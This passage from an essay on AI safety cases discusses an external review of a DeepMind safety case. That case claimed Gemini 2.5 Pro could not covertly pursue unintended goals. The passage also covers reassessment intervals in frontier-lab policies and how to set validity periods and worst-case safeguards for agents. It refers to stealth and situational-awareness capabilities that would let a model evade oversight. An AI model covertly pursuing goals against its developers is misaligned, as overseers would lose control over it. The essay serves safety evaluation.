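A developer that relies on an AI model's safety case must decide when the case expires. In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The evidence was that the model did poorly on tests of stealth and *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.

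The external reviewers looked for the period over which this case was meant to hold. The closest thing they found was a rule in the model card, which DeepMind published with the model. DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that concern it. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the level of concern either.

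This rule depends on capabilities growing slowly enough between tests. The reviewers object that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase abilities that could invalidate its own case. They want the case to include an argument about which observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also recommend that reviewers ask how long the case is valid and why.

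Developers have set the interval between assessments in several ways. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later that year, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 of that policy, from February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months. California law also requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

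Reviewing a case at fixed intervals ensures that somebody rechecks it, but the system can change the day after a report. Giving an agent access to a new tool may matter more than months of further training. The developer has to define the system a case covers before it can say which changes would invalidate the case. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind's case covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind may have had a system model that answered these questions, but it didn't publish one with the case.

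The reviewers spent about four person-months over three months and published their findings in April 2026, after Google had released newer models. A review at that pace can improve the next safety case, but it can't protect people from a model the company replaces before the review ends.

### When a revisable claim is enough

Defenders of revisable claims can argue that engineering has never offered any other kind. Leveson's method assumes that some assumptions will be wrong from the start and others will become wrong later. A company could claim, "We have found every hazard in this model, these are the assumptions behind it, and these results would make us withdraw the claim." This is more honest than an unconditional claim, and more useful because outsiders can check it. It may well be enough for the emergency brake, because late starts are much more common than collisions, the company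 can restrict the brake in rain within days, and the alternative is a human driver who also makes mistakes.

The argument depends on learning about a problem before it causes an unacceptable loss. Suppose each unknown kind of failure causes 99 near misses for every loss, in random order, and that engineers notice and repair it after its first appearance. Each kind then has a 1 per cent chance of first appearing as a loss. With 50 unknown kinds, the chance that at least one begins with a loss is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. A car company might accept this risk for a dented bumper, but it can't for a disaster. Engineers also fail to notice some near misses, which raises the risk.

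The DeepMind reviewers counted harm as severe if a single incident cost more than $1 billion, killed at least 100 people or caused thousands of casualties. Withdrawing a claim after such an incident would help only with later ones. The developer would therefore need evidence before deployment that the first unexpected incident can't be that severe, and monitoring can't supply that evidence.

For such cases, Leveson advises planning for an assumption to fail even if that seems unlikely. At Fukushima, the designers built a sea wall to withstand the waves they considered likely. Under worst-case analysis, they would also have had to make sure that a wave coming over the wall could not cut off all power to the plant. A developer could apply this to a coding agent by keeping it away from systems where one bad change could cause a severe loss. That protects people only if the system model includes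 every route from the agent to those systems, so the developer has to validate at least that part of the model before the agent starts work.
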